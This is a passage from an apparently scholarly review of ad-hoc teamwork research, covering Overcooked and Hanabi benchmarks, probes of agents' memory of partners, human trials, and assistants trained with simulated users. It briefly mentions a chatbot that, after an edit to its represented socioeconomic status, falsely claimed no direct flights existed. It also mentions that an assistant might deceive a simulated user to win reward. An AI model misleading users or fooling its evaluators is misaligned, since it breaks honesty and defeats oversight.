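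The same idea can be used to separate the two causes, by showing the agent the unfamiliar situations without letting it practise with the unfamiliar partners. Gessler and colleagues therefore had their ten agents practise only with copies of themselves, but starting from states saved during games between different agents. If the gap disappears, it was probably due to unfamiliar situations, and if it remains, it may be due to conventions.

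In the original Overcooked, the saved states reduced the gap in Coordination Ring from 118 points to 71, a smaller improvement than in Counter Circuit or Forced Coordination. The other two layouts already had almost no gap. Unfamiliar situations thus explain much, but probably not all, of the failure in this game.

The separation isn't perfect, because all ten agents drew their starting states from the same store. This may have led them to form the same habits, which would also raise their scores when paired. The states also came from games between the agents later used as test partners. A stricter test would use states from a separate group of agents.

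OvercookedV2 adds kitchens where covering more situations in training shouldn't be enough to work with an unfamiliar partner. The cooks see only nearby squares, the recipe varies, and only one of them can see which soup to make. Serving the wrong soup loses points. In the "grounded" kitchens, a cook can give up points to press a button that shows both cooks the recipe. The "test-time" kitchens have no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was right, so they could work out a code as they play. The "demo" kitchens have neither the button nor this feedback, so the uninformed cook has to watch which ingredients its partner uses.

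The table covers the simpler kitchen of each kind. Each cell lists an agent's average score with copies of itself, followed by its average score with agents from other runs.

| Training method | Grounded | Test-time | Demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play from saved states | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
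| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Even with saved states, huge gaps remained in the grounded and test-time kitchens, so conventions probably matter there. Saved states helped much more in the demo kitchen, which suggests that unfamiliar situations were still a large part of the difficulty. Fictitious co-play had the smallest gaps, but mainly because its agents scored poorly with every partner. Gessler and colleagues think it might have done better with a larger population.

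These kitchens come closer to testing goal inference than the original game. Only one player knows the recipe, but both earn points for following it, so the recipe corresponds to θ in an assistance game. In the demo kitchens, an agent that sees its partner add an onion should conclude that the order is for onion soup. But the possible recipes are the same in training and testing, so the agent never has to infer a new one.

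### Sequence models that don't adapt

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* uses OvercookedV2 to test agents meant to adapt during an interaction. Its benchmark, ICRL4AHT (May 2026), tests in-context reinforcement learning, in which a sequence model such as a transformer chooses each action based on the record of play so far. The model's weights stay fixed during the test, so it can adapt only by using that record.

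The researchers first created 80 partners per kitchen, using fictitious co-play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi. They trained a separate agent from scratch with each partner and recorded how it improved. They then used these records to train two main kinds of sequence model. Algorithm distillation predicts the learning agent's next action, in the hope that the model will learn how to improve. The decision-pretrained transformer predicts the action the fully trained agent would have taken.

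The researchers wrote four families of scripted partners, which chose different actions from the trained partners in most situations. They tested two models with these partners in six familiar kitchens and two new ones. They conclude that the models often did worse than an agent acting at random, but their averages for each kitchen are more mixed. The models did worse than random play in 5 of 16 comparisons, one for each model in each kitchen, and three of those 5 were in the new kitchens. In most of the familiar kitchens, the models did slightly better than random play.

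Many of these scores depend more on the partner than on the model. In four of the six familiar kitchens, both models scored exactly 0 with the two least capable families and exactly 40 with the most capable one. Random play scored between 35 and 40 with that last family, which evidently makes soup without help. The zeros are ambiguous too, because a raw score doesn't show whether a better agent could have scored above 0 with those partners. Normalised scores would help. The failures in one wide kitchen are easier to interpret. Both models had negative averages there with every family, while random play scored 0, so they were causing the team to serve the wrong soup.

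The stronger result is that the models showed no clear improvement as they saw more of a partner. Average scores in the last 20 episodes were close to those in the first 20. Showing the models their partner's actions directly had inconsistent effects, and larger models and longer records made only modest differences. Scores were moderately higher with new partners made by the same methods as the training partners, but they still didn't clearly rise during the interaction. Models that were good at type-fitting should have improved on this easier test.

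The finding covers sequence models that learn from stored records, including a third kind trained to maximise reward instead of copying actions. It doesn't cover agents that practise directly with a population of partners, as in ordinary fictitious co-play, ROTATE or hidden-utility self-play. ICRL4AHT used some of these methods to create training partners but didn't test the agents those methods are meant to produce. It also didn't test AssistanceZero or general-purpose language models. All its games had two players, and the partners never adapted to the agent.

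### Hanabi with imitations of people

Hanabi is a useful contrast with Overcooked because a player who misreads a hint can't look at the table to see what needs doing. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built test partners from more than 147,000 games that people had played on the website hanab.live. They first trained networks to imitate the players. With imitation alone, the networks were brittle, scoring zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games with copies of themselves. Further training by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated style, cut that rate to 0.1% or less.

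The finished proxies still resembled the people in the data. In two-player games they predicted 63% of human moves correctly, three to eight percentage points below pure imitation. They also gave hints about as often as people did.

Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server so that developers can't train with them. A team has to register its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. For training, developers can use 3,079 of the human games. The table shows average scores with the proxies, out of 25:

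| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitation of people | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Imitation plus self-play | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Imitation alone | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| The proxies with their own copies | 22.8 | 20.9 |

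Off-belief learning, which did best with two players, uses no human data. It trains agents to interpret a move by what it directly reveals about the cards, without assuming that the partner follows a private code. The fictitious co-play agent trained with 144 partners from 36 self-play runs but scored five points less than an agent trained with an imitation of people, probably because self-play partners can have many different conventions without any resembling those that people use. With three players, however, the two agents scored about the same, and Dizdarević and colleagues trained the fictitious co-play agent only once. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games and had no special training, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

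The players whose games were used to train the proxies all used one family of conventions, which they learned and combined in different ways. An agent that does well with the proxies may therefore struggle with casual players who don't know those conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check on the proxies is to have people play with them, but leave that to future work.

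## What agents' internal states encode about their partners

Researchers can't tell from benchmark scores whether an agent has worked out what its partner wants or is only reacting to the state of the kitchen, but they can look for more direct evidence inside its network. An agent with memory carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next, and anything it remembers about its partner must be stored there.

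### What a probe can show

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train after the agent has finished learning. They record the hidden state h in many episodes and label each recording with a fact about the partner, such as whether it was fast or slow. For each label y they fit a list of weights w_y and a constant b_y, so that

p(y | h) is proportional to exp(w_y · h + b_y),

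and then test the probe on recordings they had set aside. The agent itself doesn't change. If the probe beats chance, the hidden state contains information about the partner. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so a high score also suggests that the network has already put the information into a convenient form.

An agent may not use the information that a probe finds in its hidden state. Suppose an agent's memory includes a count of the soups served so far. Slow partners keep the count low, so a probe can recover the partner's speed from it, even if the agent treats fast and slow partners alike. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. To find out whether the agent uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the agent acts differently.

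### Partners with different speeds

The most detailed probing study of agents trained with varied partners is *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025). Their agents played Overcooked with partners who could do two subtasks, filling the pots and serving the soup. Each partner had a separate speed for each subtask, set by how many steps it had to wait between actions. In training, these waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps. The agent couldn't see the waits, but it had an extra action for choosing which subtask its partner worked on. Training rewarded the agent only for making soup, with no reward for modelling its partner.

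Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One had no memory, one trained with a single unchanging partner, and one trained with the full range of partners but couldn't choose their subtasks. Across five small kitchens, the main agent made more soup than the agent without memory and the agent trained with one partner. It was also better at giving partners the subtask they were faster at.

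The researchers then trained probes to predict a partner's speed at each subtask from the agent's hidden state, averaged over the episode so far. At the start of the episode, the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose during the episode for all three agents with memory, most of all for the main agent. It was lowest for the agent that couldn't assign subtasks, lower even than for the agent that had trained with only one partner.

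A strong encoding therefore required a decision that depended on the partner's speed, as well as varied training partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues similarly found, when choosing the agent's own speed, that a faster agent settled on a strategy that ignored its partner's abilities. However, part of the difference between the probes may come from the decision itself. An agent that has just assigned its partner to serving may hold that choice in its hidden state, and the choice alone is a clue to which subtask the partner does faster.

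The test partners' waits came from the list 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10, which shares 2 and 3 with the training list, so 4 of the 25 possible test combinations could also have come up in training. The other values are each within one step of a training value. The probes' test was even easier, because they were trained and tested on the same partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded 20 episodes with each partner in each kitchen, trained the probes on 16 of them and tested on the other 4. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising individual partners. Leaving some partners out of the probes' training would have been a stricter test.

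In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an agent with partners whose speeds sometimes changed partway through an episode, then tested it in episodes of 600 steps. At step 300, they replaced a partner who was fast at filling pots and slow at serving with one who had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the change in all three kitchens, and the agent moved its partner from mostly filling pots to mostly serving. On a two-dimensional map of the agent's hidden states, its hidden state moved from the area typical of the first kind of partner to the area typical of the second. The agent was evidently still tracking its partner's behavior halfway through the episode. But its hidden state and its choices changed together, so the experiment can't show that one caused the other.

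Even agents that saw only their own square and what they were holding could adapt. With new partners who differed in how often they moved at random, these "blind" agents averaged 9.4 soups per episode. A blind agent trained with one partner averaged 5.8, and one without memory averaged 1.1.

The memory encoded these partners' ability, so the study is good evidence that agents can learn about their partners without being told to. It provides no evidence about whether agents infer goals, because all the partners wanted soup.

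### Probes for skill and intention

Zhang, Liang and colleagues reached a similar result with a less artificial kind of ability in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). They trained an agent in many generated kitchens with a population of self-play partners and less skilled snapshots of them. The agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what the partner does. A probe could classify the partner as an early, middle or late snapshot from the agent's hidden state, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. The same kind of probe failed on an agent trained by self-play without the prediction task.

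Zhang and colleagues also applied the probes while people played with the agent. On average, the people whom the probes classed as late snapshots reported the most experience with Overcooked, although the classes matched reported experience only loosely. The agent's choices also varied with its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, and in a different pot if its partner was weak, so that at least one soup got started. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hidden state captures broad skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do.

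Work on intentions goes back at least to *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018), which used a task where three agents share a reward for covering three landmarks. A probe of one agent's network predicted the landmark where another agent would finish with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Probes trained on what the agent observed did worse, so the network had made the information easier to read. Probes trained on the agent's actions did no better than chance.

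This "intention" differs from a goal in an assistance game, because any landmark suited any agent as long as no other agent took it. The networks also had no memory and didn't observe the other agents' velocities, so they couldn't tell which way another agent was moving. The probe's success may largely reflect current positions, since an agent already close to a landmark will often end up there.

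The study also shows that a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. After ordinary training, each agent had a favourite landmark. In one run, the third agent finished at the third landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination without any evidence from the current episode. Matiisen and colleagues then paired each agent from this run with two scripted partners that always went to fixed landmarks. The team covered all three landmarks in 65% to 78% of episodes when the free landmark was the agent's favourite, but in only 2% or 3% when it was the agent's least favourite. Shuffling the agents' positions in the team in every training episode largely fixed this. The 50% to 70% figure comes from agents trained that way.

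### What explicit partner models learn to predict

Some agents have a separate network for modelling the partner, which passes a summary to the part that chooses actions. What the summary contains depends on what that network learns to predict:

| Agent | What its partner model learns to predict |
|---|---|
| LIAM | What the partner currently observes and does |
| MeLIBA | The partner's actions |
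| OMG | Features of a future state, treated as the partner's subgoal |
| TALENTS | The partner's next action |
| PIP | Where the partner is and what it will do |
| AssistanceZero | The finished house and the partner's next action |

*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces LIAM. In one test, the agent had a colour that only its partner could see. After ten steps, LIAM identified both this colour and the partner's action more than 90% of the time, so it had learned hidden information about what the partner saw. TALENTS, from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, uses its predictions to choose the group of training partners that best matches a new partner's moves.

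Only AssistanceZero's model trains directly on the partner's goal. The other models can do well while representing very little about the goal, because most actions don't depend on it. A cook standing at a pot with an onion will probably put it in, and a cook halfway down a corridor will probably keep walking. Suppose a partner's goal affects only one move in twenty, and that move has two equally likely options. A model that predicts the other nineteen moves perfectly but doesn't represent the goal at all will be right 97.5% of the time. Representing the goal would add only 2.5 percentage points, though the move it affects may be the one that matters for helping.

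Predicting actions can still lead a network to encode goals. In the foraging experiments by Taylor-Davies and colleagues, action prediction helped most when the agent had no other information about its partner's goal, which suggests that the summary contained information about that goal. But a network can also predict actions from habits. If a person always turns left, it can predict the turn without encoding what they want.

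PIP ("Predicting Intention of Partner") is an example of how loosely researchers use the word "intention". Yang and colleagues designed it for games in which the partner is often out of sight. One part estimates where the partner is and where it will be. Another predicts its actions, with separate outputs for the next few moves and for longer-term tendencies. Neither part has to represent why the partner is going there.

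### Estimating ability when the goal is known

Another approach is to estimate the partner's abilities explicitly, which removes the need for a probe. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether they can handle plates. After each task, the agent draws 500 possible lists and plans how a team with each list would have done the task. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what actually happened. The estimated probability that the partner has capability i is then

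P(cᵢ = 1) ≈ (kept lists that include capability i) / (all kept lists).

In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the agent's estimates of what its partner could do were almost perfect after five tasks. In a version of Overcooked with 10 capabilities, about two of the estimates were still wrong. The agent gave its simulated partners fewer jobs they couldn't do, but it was hardly any better at anticipating which jobs they would choose. Several plans produce soup equally well, so knowing what a partner can do isn't enough to predict which plan they will follow.

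People's capabilities were harder still to infer. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 people, who played under imposed restrictions such as not being able to pick up vegetables. The original method rejected nearly all its guesses, because it compared each one with a single plan that people seldom followed. A second version compared each guessed list of capabilities with up to 50 different plans. This reduced the average share of wrong capabilities from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39 and from 0.46 to 0.27 for the three sets of restrictions. The first set seems to remove three capabilities out of ten, so assuming that people could do everything would have given an error of about 0.30, almost the same as the second version's 0.29.

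The method depends on the agent knowing the goal. If a person leaves a heavy box in the hall, they may be unable to lift it or may want it there. An agent can rule out the second explanation if it knows the box belongs upstairs, but an assistant that has to infer the goal can't rule it out.

### Changing the encoded goal

Stronger evidence would come from changing the goal encoded in the network and seeing the agent's help change to match. For example, an agent might fetch drinks for tea drinkers and coffee drinkers. Researchers could save its hidden state after it watches a coffee drinker, then insert that state while it helps a tea drinker. If the agent relies on the encoded goal, it should fetch coffee, at least until the person's behaviour corrects it. Swapping the states recorded with two tea drinkers who walk differently shouldn't change the drink. Changing only the part of the state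 that a probe uses to read the goal would leave the agent's other memories intact.

No published experiment appears to have changed the internal state of an agent trained on a varied population of partners and checked whether its help changed to match. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a similar test, which would give an agent its memory from an earlier episode and see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Even if swapping the state for a partner who wants tea with the state for one who wants coffee changed the agent's help correctly, the agent could still be matching partners to types it met in training, since both goals were in training. If editing the state to represent a new goal produced the right help, that would be much harder to explain this way.

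In a simpler test, Yang and colleagues deleted information instead of changing it. When they set the message from PIP's partner model to zero, the agent acted differently and scored lower, especially with partners who spent the most time out of view. So the agent uses its partner model, but the deleted message was about locations and actions.

Researchers have made more precise edits to agents' own plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes marking squares on the short route through a game level as ones the agent will never use, then checking whether it takes a longer route. Such edits can fail even when the information affects the agent's behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes copying in internal activity from a run in which the agent or its target was somewhere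 else. Copying one layer at a time never changed the agent's next move in 456 attempts, while copying every layer always did.

The closest evidence about human partners comes from chatbots. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found that probes could read a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal activity. Changing the chatbot's internal representation of these attributes changed its answers. It had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's represented socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that no direct flights existed. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) also reports effective edits to demographic attributes, and *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) tests 13 user attributes in three language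 models. These attributes describe who the user is rather than the user's goal.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, comes nearest to editing a goal. In the test messages, people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. Both versions end with the same words and differ only in the sentence before them. In all six chat models tested, a probe identified what the person wanted almost perfectly, even for phrasings it hadn't trained on. On those phrasings, a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

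The models didn't always act on this information. When people wanted recognition, one small model left out unwanted feedback only 65% of the time. This rose to 98% when Kwon pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that represented wanting recognition. Two other models also improved clearly, and the remaining three already did well. Pushing in the opposite direction produced more feedback, and none of 48 random pushes of the same size had as large an effect.

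It is less certain that the edit changed what the model took the person to want. When people had asked for feedback, the same edit also cut the share of replies containing it from 77% to 7% in one model. The edit could have made the model treat the person as wanting recognition, or only made it less likely to criticise. Kwon argues against the second explanation because the edit's direction was nearly unrelated to one fitted to whether replies contained feedback, though the latter direction was a noisy estimate. The result also didn't extend to every goal. Probes could distinguish people who wanted sympathy from those who wanted solutions with 71% to 86% accuracy, but edits along random directions changed the replies as much as edits along the direction meant to represent the goal.

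## Trials with human participants

People learn while they play and may not want exactly what the researchers assume, so several teams have tested their agents with real people, mostly in Overcooked.

### The first Overcooked trials

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. One had trained by self-play, and another had trained in a group of agents that learned together. The third had trained with a human model, a network that imitated recorded players.

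The agent trained with the human model outscored the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner did significantly better than two people playing together. Rigid habits held back the self-play agents. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

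Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) ran the first human trial of fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid study participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents, and after every second game said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups overall. Participants also preferred it to agents trained through self-play, in a group, or with a model of a human player.

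The fictitious co-play agent was more flexible than the other agents. In kitchens with two pots, it used its main pot about 56% of the time, close to people's 57%, while the others relied heavily on one pot. But Strouse and colleagues note that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't produce agents that infer human preferences in general.

### GAMMA, GOAT and varied kitchens

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tested GAMMA, which generates new training partners from recorded games. Eighty people from Prolific played one-minute games with nine agents. The two kitchens were Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot. Eight of the agents formed four pairs. Both agents in a pair relied on the same source of partners, but only one used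 GAMMA. The table gives their average scores:

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, without GAMMA | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-Strategy Counter, without GAMMA | Multi-Strategy Counter, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum entropy | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight comparisons. The one loss and the gain over maximum-entropy training in Counter Circuit were both small enough to be due to chance. The ninth agent, which combined maximum-entropy partners with human recordings, did best in both kitchens, scoring 91 and 93.

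Liang and colleagues found that training on human recordings beat fictitious co-play by a wide margin, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. Strouse and colleagues used 32 self-play partners and only a few recorded games per kitchen, while Liang and colleagues used eight self-play partners and more human recordings. The ranking of the two methods may therefore depend on how much data or how many partners each one gets.

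Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT in the same two kitchens. GOAT searches GAMMA's partners for those its agent handles badly. Forty people each played six games, with a different kind of agent in every game. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method, but that comparison left out the version of GAMMA that also used human recordings. In Counter Circuit, GOAT was not significantly better than GAMMA or maximum-entropy training. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score. The earlier trial casts some doubt on this, since the version of GAMMA with human recordings scored 91 in that kitchen and the version GOAT was compared with scored 81.

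The significance tests in these two trials probably overstate how certain the results are. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two agents were equally good. The smallest p-values are around 10⁻¹¹³ for GAMMA and 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for GOAT. Tests using one score per person, with 80 or 40 people, could hardly produce values that small. The calculations may have treated many measurements from the same games as independent.

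Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, paired people with their cross-environment agent, which had practised with copies of itself in many kitchens. It outscored agents trained with a population of partners, and participants rated it above all the other agents for cooperation. An agent can therefore be a good partner for people without having practised with varied partners. Gessler and colleagues' results with unfamiliar starting situations also support this conclusion.

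### Cooks with their own tastes

In the hidden-utility trial, Yu and colleagues divided 60 volunteers into five groups, one for each kitchen. Unusually, the volunteers began by playing however they liked with four agents, and ranked the agents by how much they helped. They then tried to score as many points as possible. In the free-play stage, they clearly preferred the agent trained by hidden-utility self-play.

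The scoring stage produced more detailed measurements. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, Yu and colleagues counted what each agent added to pots that already held some tomatoes. They also recorded scores in the Many Orders kitchen, which has three pots:

| Agent | Correct additions to a tomato pot | Wrong additions to a tomato pot | Score in Many Orders | Soups the agent took from the middle pot in Many Orders |
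|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 0 | 0.37 | 317 | 1.93 |
| Maximum entropy | 0 | 0.41 | 321 | 2.03 |
| Trajectory diversity | 0 | 0.38 | 324 | 1.33 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 1.41 | 0.21 | 383 | 5.64 |

When the hidden-utility agent added something to a tomato pot, it was right 87% of the time, while the other agents were always wrong. With people who preferred onions, it scored 340, about the same as the other agents' 325 to 344.

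This result is the best evidence from human participants that sampling partners' rewards makes an agent more accommodating. It is weaker evidence that the agent infers its partner's goals, because the visible tomatoes and the bonus points in training could explain it, as they could in the tests with scripted partners. People may also have started more tomato soups with this agent because they had learned during free play that it would help finish them.

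The higher score in Many Orders probably has little to do with tastes. The other agents tended to ignore the middle pot, so their teams made less use of the kitchen. In the three onion-only kitchens, the hidden-utility agent clearly led only in Counter Circuit, where it was better at passing onions across the counter.

### Building from a hidden plan

The AssistanceZero trial tested an assistant trained to serve its partner's hidden goal. Laidlaw and colleagues gave each of 16 people a different house from the test set, shown as a transparent blueprint in the game. The assistants couldn't see the blueprint and had never encountered the house. Each person built their house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. People get faster at building a house they have built before,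 so the researchers varied the order so that each condition came equally often in each position. They didn't tell participants which assistant was which.

Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert, with margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5 points. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The significance test was one-sided, meaning that only an improvement could count as significant, which makes significance easier to reach.

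Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others that were wrong for the same reason, as it did with the wall that was one block too high. In another recorded game, a player started a roof, and the assistant continued it while the player worked elsewhere. In both cases, the assistant used what the person's actions revealed about that particular house to work on parts the person hadn't touched.

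But the houses were in a familiar style. If an assistant has learned from its training houses that walls usually have a level top, it needs only one correction to work out the height.

### High scores and preferred partners

People don't always prefer the agent that scores highest. In Strouse and colleagues' trial, people significantly preferred the agent trained with a human model to the agent trained in a group, although teams with either agent delivered about as many soups. Liang and colleagues found that adding GAMMA to training on human recordings lowered the average score in Multi-Strategy Counter from 85 to 78 but improved people's ratings. GOAT made a large gain in score in the same kitchen but was not clearly less frustrating to play with than its rivals.

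Participants' comments suggest some reasons. People liked agents that moved out of their way and behaved predictably. They disliked agents that carried onions around for no apparent purpose, and one person complained that an agent did everything itself and ignored the onions they had put out for it. A team's score doesn't show whether the person and the agent shared the work or the person had to work around the agent.

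*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes a larger comparison, in which 241 people each played four games of Hanabi with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. Agents that scored better with other agents didn't necessarily get higher ratings for teamwork, so cross-play scores are a poor guide to which agents people like, at least in this game. The comparison doesn't show that people disliked the agents they themselves scored well with.

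Agents based on off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings and also did best with the human proxies in Dizdarević and colleagues' two-player tests. People may find these agents easier to understand because they don't rely on a private code.

Ratings can also be unreliable, because participants may misjudge whether an agent has learned from them. One of Liang and colleagues' participants began putting onions on the counter to save time, saw the agent do the same, and concluded that it had learned from them. It may have, or it may put onions on the counter with everyone. To find out, researchers would have to compare this with how the agent behaves when its partner never uses the counter.

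Teams have also tended to write their own questions, which makes ratings hard to compare between trials. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops standard questionnaires to measure how cooperative a partner seems. Its data include a Hanabi trial in which 94 people each played two games with another person and two with each of two artificial agents.

### When the person does the adapting

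In most simulations the partner's policy is fixed, so only the agent can adjust during a game, but in a trial the person can adjust too. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn which way a self-play agent kept trying to go and stay out of its path. They suspect this is why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with a simulated human.

Suppose a stubborn agent and its partner score 40 points in their first game and 90 once the person has learned the agent's route, while a flexible agent and its partner score 85 at first and 90 later. If researchers look only at later games, the two agents seem equally good, even though the person did all the inference with the stubborn agent. Scores from the first minute would be more informative.

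Liang and colleagues found that people's scores rose during the session. About half their participants described themselves as novices at Overcooked, so some of the gain must come from learning the game itself. Randomising the order of the agents spreads this practice evenly among them, but it doesn't show whether the person or the agent adapted during a particular game.

Incentives can add to the problem. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes a trial of the COLE method in which 130 students could earn a bonus in each kitchen for reaching a target score. The bonus kept the students attentive but also gave them a reason to adapt to whatever the agent did. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people in their scoring stage may have adapted to the agents, and partly for this reason they also counted individual placements.

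Longer games give an agent more time to adapt. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes a trial of TALENTS in which people played a four-minute game with each of three agents. The games were this long partly to make adaptation within a game easier to see. People also have more time to adapt in a longer game, so researchers still have to measure the agent's adaptation and the person's separately.

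### Assigned goals and small samples

Most trials tell participants what to want. The table compares the trials whose results bear most directly on how well agents help people:

| Agent being tested | People | Partners for each person | Main measures | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with a human model, 2019 | 60 | One agent | Score | Make soup |
| Fictitious co-play, 2021 | 114 | Several agents | Soups delivered, preferences | Make soup |
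| Hidden-utility self-play, 2023 | 60 | Four agents | Ranking, score, placements | Free choice, then make soup |
| GAMMA, 2024 | 80 | Nine agents | Score, ratings | Make soup |
| GOAT, 2025 | 40 | Six agents | Score, ratings | Make soup |
| AssistanceZero, 2025 | 16 | Two assistants and a human expert | Blocks placed and broken, ratings | Build an assigned house |

An assigned goal makes success easy to measure, because the researchers know what the person is trying to do. But someone following a blueprint has a complete, fixed plan, while someone designing their own house may start with only a rough idea and may decide they like a mistake the assistant makes. The free-play stage of the hidden-utility trial comes closest to this second situation, but its rankings can't show whether an agent worked out what each person wanted.

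Small samples also limit what a trial can show about differences between participants. With 60 volunteers in five kitchens, the hidden-utility trial had only about 12 people per kitchen, and fewer who preferred tomatoes. AssistanceZero's 16 participants each had a different house, so a difference between two people's results could come from the person or the house.

Comparisons with human helpers often rest on weaker evidence. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a trial of CoMeDi with 25 people from Prolific and a separate group of eight who also played with an expert in person. The eight played with the expert last, so practice with the AI agents could explain part of the expert's advantage. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem by varying when the human helper appeared, but they used only one helper.

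### A trial to separate goal inference from type-fitting

A more decisive trial could use the Minecraft building game. Each participant would design two structures of a kind absent from training, such as two bridges with identical supports but different decks. A coin toss would decide which one they build, and the assistant would see neither design. After the participant had finished the supports and placed a few blocks of the deck, researchers would record the first block the assistant then placed that fitted only one of the designs.

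Because of the coin toss, an assistant that ignored those first deck blocks would choose the right design about half the time. So would one that treated the person as a familiar kind of house builder and kept building a house. An assistant that infers new goals should do better. The researchers would need designs for which extending the nearest row of blocks gives no advantage.

If the assistant's true success rate is 70% and each person provides one such test, then 50 people would give the researchers nearly an 80% chance of showing that the assistant beats a coin toss, and 16 people would give them about a 25% chance.

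The same people should also do the test with two ordinary houses that differ only in their roofs. If the assistant succeeds with houses but fails with bridges, it probably can't infer goals unlike those in training. If it fails with both, it may be bad at inferring real people's goals in general.

To measure how much the person helps, researchers could first record each participant building alone. They would then show the assistant the start of the recording and let it act only after the first deck blocks were in place. The person in the recording can't react to the assistant or exaggerate for its benefit, so any success would come from the assistant. If it did much better in live games, people were probably teaching it.

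A final version would test deference by asking the person to switch to their other design partway through. A deferential assistant should start helping with the new deck, even if that means removing blocks it has just placed. AssistanceZero might well fail this test, because its training partners never changed their plans during a game.

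## Language-model assistants trained with simulated users

The same kind of training can use conversations. One language model plays a user with a hidden intent, such as getting a short speech for a retirement party, and a second model plays the assistant. The simulated user might begin with only "help me write a speech", so the assistant has to find out the rest. The assistant then receives a reward based on how well it met the intent.

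### A conversation as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how their approach could extend to chat. The actions are messages, and the state is the conversation so far. The hidden θ is a written description of a task, which the developer draws from a large collection. The human model is a language model prompted to act as a person with that task. At the end, another language model uses the description to judge whether the assistant completed the task.

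They expect two advantages over the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which compares conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. An assistant rewarded for the whole conversation has a reason to ask a question now if the answer will improve a later reply. It also has less reason to deceive, because fooling the simulated user doesn't fool a judge who knows the task.

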